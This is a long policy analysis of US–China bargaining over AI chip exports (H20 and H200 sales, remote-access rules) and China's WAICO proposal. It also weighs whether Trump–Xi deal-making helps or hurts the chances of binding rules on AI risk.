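The H200 was a compromise between the H20 and Blackwell. It belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but by the Commerce Department's measure it has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. When Trump announced the sales on 8 December 2025, he said that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". AMD and Intel would get similar terms, while Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, would stay off limits. Trump said Xi had "responded positively", but Beijing did not promise to let Chinese companies buy the chips.

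The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. Prosecutors were treating unlicensed exports of the H200 as a threat to national security while the president was starting to allow licensed exports of the same chip.

The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule allowed case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, that fell below both 21,000 points of processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Exporters had to show that there were enough chips for American customers, keep Chinese sales of a product to no more than half its American sales, and screen buyers for military links. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.

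The testing requirement also helped with the legal problem of taxing exports. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting most of those that stay in the country. The tariff would apply to an H200 bound for China when it arrived for testing. The government would get its share through a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

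### Two ways to read the sales

Defenders say the sales keep China dependent on American hardware. In July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The dependence comes mostly from software. Developers usually write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code, and a company that can still buy Nvidia's has little reason to switch. Each sale also deprives Huawei of money and of a customer who would help it find faults in its chips.

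Choosing which chip to sell is difficult because any chip good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's will also help them train stronger models. The H20 was relatively safe to sell, but Beijing could steer companies away from it without giving up much. The H200 is more tempting, but it is also more useful to a rival.

Making China dependent on American chips also requires China to be willing to buy them. Lutnick's remark offended Chinese officials, according to the *Financial Times*, but the April cut-off had already given them enough reason to want a second supplier, even an inferior one.

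Critics think the administration sold a security measure for money. When the 15% arrangement became public, Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should not sell the H20 at any price if doing so endangers national security, and has no reason to charge for the licence if it doesn't. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, added that charging would lead both China and American allies to conclude that security principles were negotiable.

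The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. Officials can reasonably think that the commercial benefits of selling a chip outweigh a small risk, and a government may tax a profitable trade that it permits. But the payment does not reduce the risk. The Treasury receives the money, while others would bear any harm from a stronger Chinese military. The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

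Money was probably not the main motive, however. If Nvidia had sold $8 billion of H20s every quarter, the 15% share would have brought in about $4.8 billion a year, less than 0.1% of federal spending. Lutnick and Bessent said the H20 helped to secure rare earths, a larger gain. By their account, Washington eased a security restriction in exchange for relief from a Chinese one. That is a more serious bargain than a 15% fee, though critics could still dislike it.

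### Licences without orders

Beijing responded to the H200 much as it had to the H20, but less consistently. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the chip out. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. News outlets reported in May that Washington had licensed sales to a number of Chinese buyers, but few orders followed.

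On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship its licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its revenue forecast. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, which may have influenced the decision, but the chips had so few buyers that Nvidia already had enough reason to stop.

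Nvidia plainly did not need H200 sales in China to pay for research. The results Kress was presenting showed quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, with data-centre revenue up 110%. This weakens one argument for the sales, but not the argument that they would keep Chinese developers on American technology, which does not depend on Nvidia's revenue.

### China drafts its own AI controls

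On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne described the draft that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

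The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for further open-source exports. The exemption is large because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest models that anyone can download. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The draft also listed preventing misuse as one of its aims, making it one of the few measures in this dispute for which a government has cited something close to AI risk. But China alone would decide what counts as misuse and which exports to refuse, so foreign governments would gain no assurance about how Chinese companies use the same models at home. China could also use the licences as a bargaining tool, as it has with rare-earth licences. So far it has responded to American chip controls mostly by restricting mineral exports, but once the list is final,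 it could restrict AI exports too.

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the ministry prepares the final list, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

### The American restrictions of 16 November

A month later, on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi for the third time that year, the Commerce Department filed its rule on overseas data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

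The main threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is low by the standards of frontier AI. At the rate described earlier, that many chips would take about four years to train Llama 3.1, so Chinese companies can still rent enough abroad to run or adapt models but not to compete at the frontier. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

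The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes for diversion to China. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports two exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can ship to their own operations in the five countries if they file monthly reports, and the remote-access limit does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The second exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems.

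The rule is hard to reconcile with the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. Chinese companies had bought few H200s at home, but they were renting Nvidia chips, often better ones, in South-East Asia, and their engineers kept using Nvidia's software. This was the kind of dependence Lutnick had wanted, and an operator renting out the chips could in principle cut off a customer in a day. Washington decided that the computing power Chinese developers gained mattered more than the leverage the United States gained over them.

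The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (Super intelligence is the administration's name for all AI.) A week earlier, Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for being slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers.

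American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the company is under criminal investigation. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule addresses a somewhat different practice from the alleged diversion, since shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, connects the rule to the separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips that stayed abroad.

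Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument. If he was right, the Busan trade truce had influenced American enforcement of chip controls, even though its terms did not mention AI chips. But he was guessing at Lutnick's motives. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had carried out checks on the company with the Singapore police.

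Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators had proposed that Congress review licences to export advanced chips to China. Such a law would make it harder for a president to offer chips in a negotiation.

China objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said they departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The published Busan terms do not support that complaint, because they contain no American promise to stop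 issuing chip controls. Beijing may have been referring to a private assurance, or may have meant that new restrictions violated the spirit of a truce. It had made a similar complaint about the affiliates rule a year earlier, before responding with the October controls.

Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Five days later, news broke that China had extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only for two months. The original suspension had lasted a year.

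## China's proposed world organisation for AI cooperation and the US response

While China was bargaining with Washington over chips and minerals, its premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement, and eight more followed within about two weeks. The United States has not joined. Trump's officials reject international control of AI and have voted against even an advisory panel on AI at the United Nations.

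WAICO's founding texts are mostly about spreading AI to poorer countries, rather than making binding rules on AI risk. Without American membership, it also could not bind the United States, where companies build many of the most capable models. Such rules may therefore still have to wait for a deal between Trump and Xi.

### From principles in 2023 to a proposal in 2025

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The Initiative calls on governments to keep AI under human control, test systems, and regulate them according to the risk they pose. It also calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and opposes "technological monopolies" and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. These objections were fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its chip controls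 the day before.

In 2023 China wanted the UN to host any new institution, and the Initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a body to govern AI. WAICO, however, is an independent organisation outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). China has not explained the change in much detail, but it has practical advantages. A new UN agency would need broad support among nearly 200 governments, some of them hostile to the idea. By founding its own organisation, China could choose the host city and draft the agenda before anyone else joined.

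Li announced the proposal at the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, which has strong political backing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he presented it as a way to make AI development and governance open, inclusive and equitable. He also warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Many delegates came from developing countries, which had the most reason to worry about a monopoly. Fudan University counted participants from 73 countries and regions, and reported that China was already considering Shanghai for the headquarters.

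Li gave the speech three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, and commentators compared the two. The two did differ, but China holds the conference every July, so Li was probably not responding to Trump.

The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding political document with 13 points. Most of the points concern the spread of AI: computing infrastructure, data, open-source software, uses in industry and public services, and help for developing countries. One point covers safety at some length and proposes risk assessments, a system for testing models, information sharing about threats, emergency arrangements, and research to make AI systems easier to understand. Many Western safety researchers want similar measures. However, the plan does not say who would run the tests or what should happen to models that fail.

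Xi promoted the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea, two days after he met Trump in Busan. He told the other leaders that WAICO could help countries agree on governance rules and make AI a "public good". Trump had already flown home, but the leaders of many of America's Asian trading partners were there.

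### What the founding agreement covers

The agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Safety is one of its stated purposes but gets much less space in the description of what the organisation will do.

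The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI products from different suppliers work together, and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. Technical standards can matter for safety, for example if they specify how to test a model before release. They can also simply make it easier to sell one country's equipment in another.

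Chinese state television set out three priorities for WAICO, none of which is about preventing serious harm, in a report that a Hainan news site republished as 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The first is capacity building, which includes training, joint research, technical cooperation, and better access to AI for developing countries. The second is to match governments that need AI products with suppliers and encourage countries to use AI across their economies. The third is to support the UN's work on AI and push for a "just and reasonable" system of global governance.

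The same is true of Xi's funding promises. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, says that at the 2026 conference, the day after the signing, he offered 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years to people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with South-East Asian countries and the African Union. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), by Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, also lists an AI system for weather warnings.

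Xi talked about safety in his speech. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society's conference report, that Xi's remarks on it "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor, heard from people close to China's regulators that by "safety" they mainly mean security and control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive answers out of chatbots. Chinese AI companies gave little attention to loss of human control over AI, though some Chinese safety institutes were taking more interest. A promise of "safe" AI in a Chinese-drafted agreement could therefore mean something quite different from what a British or American reader would assume.

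Graylin also reports that several people at the conference suggested, without prompting, an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Graylin adds that the standard could be linked to the UN. WAICO's announced priorities do not include a standard of this kind.

### Members, powers and status in December 2026

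By the end of July 2026, 37 countries had signed. Eight of them, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists all the signatories. Most are in Asia and Africa. The 37 include Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. No European Union member has signed, and neither have Britain, Japan, South Korea or India.

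A Chinese exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. This is somewhat generous, since they have about two-fifths of the world's people. China alone accounts for more than 40% of the group's population, and it is the only signatory whose companies compete near the frontier of AI.

Under the agreement, any country may join WAICO, and the Council, its decision-making body, may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the only other organ is a Secretariat to carry out the Council's decisions. There is no court or inspectorate, although the Council can set up subsidiary bodies.

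Reports differ on whether the organisation already exists. On 17 July Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) treated the signing as its creation. The state television report three days later called the signing "important interim progress" that laid a basis for the "formal establishment" of WAICO and for its later work. The second description is probably closer to the legal position, because governments often sign a treaty before they have completed the procedures needed to agree to be bound by it.

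Russia took that further step only on 18 November, when its government formally accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, as Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Other signatories may still be going through the same process. In August WAICO had not settled its leadership, and Blablová wrote that little was known about its funding. No budget appears to have become public since. As of early December 2026, WAICO has a signed charter and a home city but little or no visible work of its own.

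Once in force, the agreement will give its members duties under international law, but published summaries of it describe no duty to limit, test or report on any AI system. The US–China science agreement likewise has legal force but sets no binding rule on AI risk.

WAICO might in theory write such rules later. Magliveras suggests that it could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then struggle to exclude WAICO from its own discussions. But an international organisation can normally bind its members only if its charter gives it that power, which states that guard their sovereignty seldom grant. According to the Chinese state television report, WAICO is a "platform" for exchange and cooperation, and joining will not place "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development. This wording leaves some room for necessary constraints, but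 it is plainly meant to reassure governments that do not want rules.

### What the United States has rejected

The United States opposed international AI agreements before China proposed WAICO. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

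Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, argued that too many international organisations had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommended that American officials use their positions in these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian governments, and did not call for the US to withdraw.

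Under the plan, the Commerce Department was also to help companies export complete packages of chips, models, software and applications to friendly countries, as an American alternative to China's offer. Both governments wanted other countries to build on their technology, and they published their plans for this within three days of each other. The United States was mainly offering to sell its technology, while China emphasised training and models that anyone can download free.

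Although the administration disliked international bodies, its plan took some AI risks seriously. It called for government experts to test advanced models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and for tighter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The administration wanted to manage these risks through American agencies and companies, with help from allies.

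Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, stated the policy most clearly at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. He said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He also described concern about "so-called existential risk" as one of the ideological fixations that he thought hindered progress.

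This objection is partly reasonable. In a body where each country has one vote, governments with no advanced AI companies could write rules for the few countries that have them, and some of those governments would like to use AI rules to censor their critics. But neither WAICO nor the UN was proposing centralised control. A month earlier, the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel to summarise research and an annual discussion among governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has the power to regulate.

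The United States opposed the panel anyway. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said the panel overreached the UN's mandate. This vote is better evidence of the administration's position than Kratsios's speech, because a government that only feared centralised control could have accepted a group of scientists who write reports.

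Kratsios repeated the rejection of global governance at a summit in New Delhi the same month. Yet the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and dealt largely with the benefits of AI. The administration seems willing to sign general statements if they don't create institutions or obligations.

### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

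The day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The United States and China both belong to it. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors, partly because inspection is harder. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and it needs little space. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies'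 secrets. China has continued to call for a binding verification agreement.

Trump did not explain how AI would help. Software might compare satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and countries' own declarations, and flag a site whose purchases did not fit its stated work. This could make it easier to decide where to look, but inspectors would still need the right to enter a suspicious laboratory to determine whether it was breaking the ban.

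The proposal would use AI to check compliance with the existing ban on biological weapons, not restrict AI itself. It could still indirectly reduce one of the most serious AI risks, that a model helps someone make such a weapon. It also suggests that the administration did not oppose all international oversight. Trump was willing to consider international verification, with some role for the UN, when the subject was a weapon and the technology was likely to be American.

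China has long supported verification, so this might have been a natural subject for the two leaders. Neither side's account of their Busan meeting five weeks later mentions it, although Xi's list of areas for cooperation included infectious disease.

### What China wants from WAICO

Some analysts see WAICO chiefly as a bid for influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that China is building parallel institutions to make its approach to technology, including strong state control over information, seem normal. WAICO could do this without replacing existing bodies. It could train officials, convene ministers and draft standards, and members could then promote the same ideas at the UN. Caster concedes that China's leadership is still more aspiration than fact.

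On the evidence so far, Blablová considers WAICO a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a rule-making body. She expects China to gain a reliable group of supporters at the UN and new openings for its AI companies. Chinese norms might spread through these companies' products rather than documents, since a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also takes on the developer's choices about safety and permitted content.

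The commercial benefit is less certain. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, agrees that China wants its downloadable models to become the world's default. But a company that gives its model away cannot charge much for it, because competitors can run it too. China could gain a great deal of influence while its AI companies earn little.

The offer to developing countries still has substance. Many of them lack computing power and trained engineers, and 5,000 training places or a free model may be worth more to them than another declaration of principles. Blablová points to abrupt changes in American rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which could make China look like the steadier supplier. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua. He had his own reasons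 to be friendly, since he was promoting a UN fund for AI with much the same aims.

China has responded to critics by saying that WAICO supports the UN and excludes nobody. Xi told the conference that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. State television added that members are free to work with anyone else, so a government could join WAICO and still buy American chips.

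Open membership is a fair reply to the charge that China is building a closed bloc, but it does less to address concerns about China's influence. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far more to offer than any other member, and smaller countries may hesitate to vote against their main supplier. China's promise to share also has limits. The AI export controls it drafted three months after the signing would leave much of what WAICO's members now use unaffected, because it is already open source, but Beijing could still withhold newer systems.

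Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that in practice it will complement the UN. That seems about right, since China can gain influence by supplying useful technology. There is much less evidence that China is making a serious offer of shared rules on dangerous AI. Such an offer would probably include some obligation on China's own developers, such as outside testing of their strongest models, and China has not proposed one through WAICO.

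The organisation could still help make AI safer. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western models. If WAICO's technical standards included serious testing, they could improve models that people in dozens of countries already use. Graylin recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in work on evaluation standards. This would require little of Washington and would not oblige it to accept any rule, but the administration voted against a scientific panel, so it is unlikely to send observers to Shanghai.

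China does not seem to have made WAICO part of its bargaining with Trump. Three of the leaders' five contacts in 2025 came after Li's announcement, and none of the readouts from those three mentions the organisation. The Busan readout lists AI as a possible area for cooperation but does not mention a new body, although Xi was about to promote one at Gyeongju. Xi may have expected Trump to refuse, or preferred to use the meeting for tariffs and export controls. The two governments returned to AI risk in 2026 through a bilateral dialogue.

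## Three views on what deal-making does to the odds of AI risk rules

Trump and Xi have a transactional relationship. They trade specific concessions, such as suspended tariffs for suspended mineral controls, and neither relies much on shared rules or long-term trust. Some analysts think this raises the chance of a binding rule on AI risk, because two leaders who strike deals easily could strike one on AI. Others think it lowers the chance, because it leads both sides to treat safety measures as concessions to trade. Others think it makes little difference, because the outcome will depend on rivalry, domestic politics and accidents.

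### The case that deal-making helps

During the 2025 tariff war, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Trump's focus on bilateral deals might provide "unexpected openings" for cooperation with Beijing on dangerous AI. They wrote that shared interests drove Trump's first-term deals more than shared values did. A president who cares less about promoting a liberal international order has fewer disputes with China over issues such as human rights, and can address a shared danger without first resolving their other disputes.

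Wu (2025), a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, reached a similar conclusion in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*. Biden had framed the rivalry as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, whereas Trump, Wu wrote, "does not view China through an ideological lens". Wu wanted the two leaders to build on Busan with a broad settlement on trade, technology and Taiwan, and to start strategic talks on nuclear, space, cyber and AI threats.

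In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025), Sheng, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why two governments that both fear an AI disaster might still fail to prevent one. Suppose each government can either impose costly safety rules on its AI companies or let them race. Racing keeps a country from falling behind if the other races, and gives it a lead if the other holds back. Both governments therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Sheng adds that distrust can keep them racing even after they recognise the problem, and proposes a transactional "strategic stability dialogue" that starts from each side's interests and moves in small steps.

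Regular deal-making could help, because a government that expects to bargain again next year has something to lose by cheating now. But this works only if the other side can detect the cheating, which is much easier with soybean purchases than with the training of an AI model.

Leaders who talk often can also get a subject past their own bureaucracies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks it matters to have a "green light from the top" in Beijing. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that signals from leaders give officials "top-cover" for practical work. That seems right, since few American officials would volunteer to cooperate with China on its most sensitive technology unless they knew the president approved.

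The record of 2025 fits this argument poorly, since Trump and Xi had five contacts that year with no public sign that they discussed AI risk. In May 2026, however, they agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI, the first in two years. Frequent contact gave them opportunities to raise the subject, but they also needed a reason to do so.

A trade truce should also make cooperation easier. China has often broken off talks during a quarrel. Kimmel recalls that Beijing suspended dialogues on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that the main obstacles to AI talks are political rather than technical. She says it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before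 a round of talks.

But a truce also gives each side something to protect. American negotiators might drop a safety demand that China dislikes to keep rare earths flowing, much as Trump guessed that Lutnick had held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Trump may also be unusually able to win domestic support for an agreement. Voters who would punish a president they consider soft on China for a concession might accept it from one they consider tough, as they did when Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to Beijing in 1972. Early in 2025, Just Security's *Trump’s Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy* pointed to Trump's history of combining tough public posturing with pragmatic deals.

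Some on the American right support an AI deal. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement on AI when Xi visited in September 2026. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, called him "absolutely correct" to bring China to the table. The institute's approval suggests that he could persuade his own followers, but it is much weaker evidence that he could win two-thirds of the Senate or that the same people would defend the agreement under another president. His reputation for toughness also did not stop Rubio and other aides from blocking the Blackwell offer before Busan.

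### Trading chips for safety

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another. It can produce a deal where separate negotiations would fail. For example, China would refuse a stand-alone rule on testing AI models if it expected the delay and lost secrecy to outweigh the gain in safety. It might accept the rule if Washington also offered something that would help China more than it hurt the United States, such as access to better chips.

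Chips are the obvious candidate for a deal. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most consequential and "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. China's delegation tried to discuss export controls in Geneva in 2024.

Yet analysts who disagree about much else reject trading access to chips for AI safety commitments. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, favours talks but says Washington should refuse any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the United States should not even consider offering stronger chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source models. Kimmel would leave export controls to economic negotiators.

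There is little enthusiasm in China either. The Fudan researchers doubt that Beijing would accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. Even Wu, who wants a grand bargain, proposes trading Chinese restraint on rare earths, not commitments on AI safety, for looser American technology controls. Hurst and Trubowitz (2025) had argued months earlier, in *The fantasy of a grand bargain between America and China*, that deadlock was more likely than détente.

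The trade would also be hard to carry out. Chips are easy to count at a border, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a company tested a model properly before releasing it. China would receive chips that keep working for years, while the United States would receive a promise it might be unable to check. China would worry that Washington could stop later shipments over an unrelated quarrel. And if safety talks depended on chip sales, every dispute about chips would threaten the talks.

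Supporters of deal-making could reply that linkage can be looser than this. Calmer trade relations might make both governments readier to discuss AI, even if neither offers concessions in exchange for a particular safety measure. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse "parallel" action, a related idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. This could reduce risk without a treaty and may be the more realistic goal. But it would not produce a binding rule, because either government could stop whenever it liked.

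### The case that deal-making hurts

In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Jake Sullivan says strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", but Trump's officials have repeatedly negotiated over them. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes measures that both governments took in 2025 as "merely bargaining chips". The US measures included controls on ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear relevance to national security.

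Critics worry that if Washington lifts a security control to get magnets, Chinese officials may conclude that the control was never really about security. They would then have reason to distrust the next American proposal on AI safety. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the 15% arrangement on the H20 could significantly undermine American credibility and leverage, even though the chips themselves were unlikely to transform Chinese AI.

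A president who grants a concession as part of a deal can also withdraw it. The Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable. If China made a safety commitment in return for chips, it would expect the chips to stop coming, and would then have little reason to keep the commitment.

Countries can leave treaties too, but they usually have to give formal notice, which makes the departure conspicuous and allows other governments time to respond. A government can let an export licence lapse or slow its approvals without announcing anything.

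AI safety also has to compete with other business for the leaders' attention. Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems Hesitant to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025) quotes a researcher, Hammond, who complained that American negotiators were treating the H20, a "world historic technology", as "akin to soybeans". He objected to the terms at least as much as to the sale, because he thought Washington could have got more in return. His remark therefore supports arguments for harder bargaining as well as arguments against bargaining over chips at all.

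Soybean sales are easier to defend in negotiations than AI rules, because farmers notice quickly if China stops buying, and they vote. If negotiators drop a proposal for testing AI models, no company loses a sale and few voters hear about it. Liu notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that the White House's account of the May 2026 summit included at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft. The leaders also created a Board of Trade, but it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out AI and advanced chips.

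However, discussing AI alongside trade can also improve the odds of AI risk rules. In September 2026 the two governments held AI talks during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations, has influence with the president that few AI specialists have. But he is also responsible for tariffs and rare earths, and if a safety demand threatened progress on those, he would have strong reasons to drop it.

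Finally, critics say personal deals leave nobody to carry them out. Liu describes the arrangement that emerged from Beijing as "bilateral, leader-centric, and transactional", and says governments can delay purchases or quietly revise them. She thinks a standing body is worth more than any particular order because it gives the two sides a place to keep bargaining. Wu seems to agree, saying in The East is Read's *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* that the new relationship will depend on execution, mechanisms and how the two countries handle Taiwan.

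Institutions don't guarantee much either. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel. Beijing did not want to use the line. Critics of personal deals can fairly answer that reviving a channel that lacks political support is still easier than building a new one.

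Trump and Xi may also be creating institutions. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang suggests the new trade and investment boards could stop either government from arbitrarily destroying the truce. By September the leaders had added an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### The argument about chip leverage

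Chris McGuire, who led policy on US–China AI issues at Biden's National Security Council, makes the most developed case against selling chips to China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using AI. He expects them to treat safety talks as a way to get technology, and to refuse limits on their own models, as long as they believe they can catch up.

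Before the Beijing summit, McGuire put the American lead at about eight months. He estimated that Chinese production of AI computing power in 2026 would be only about 2% of what American firms had, so China still depended heavily on American technology. He argued that Washington could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months by closing the gaps in its export controls. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on itself in return for modest limits on the United States. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to detect cheating.

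On this argument, every good chip Washington sells makes an eventual agreement less likely. McGuire still supports talks, provided they deal only with safety. He rejects two alternatives as gambles: letting China catch up and trusting it to behave, or waiting for a disaster to change its mind.

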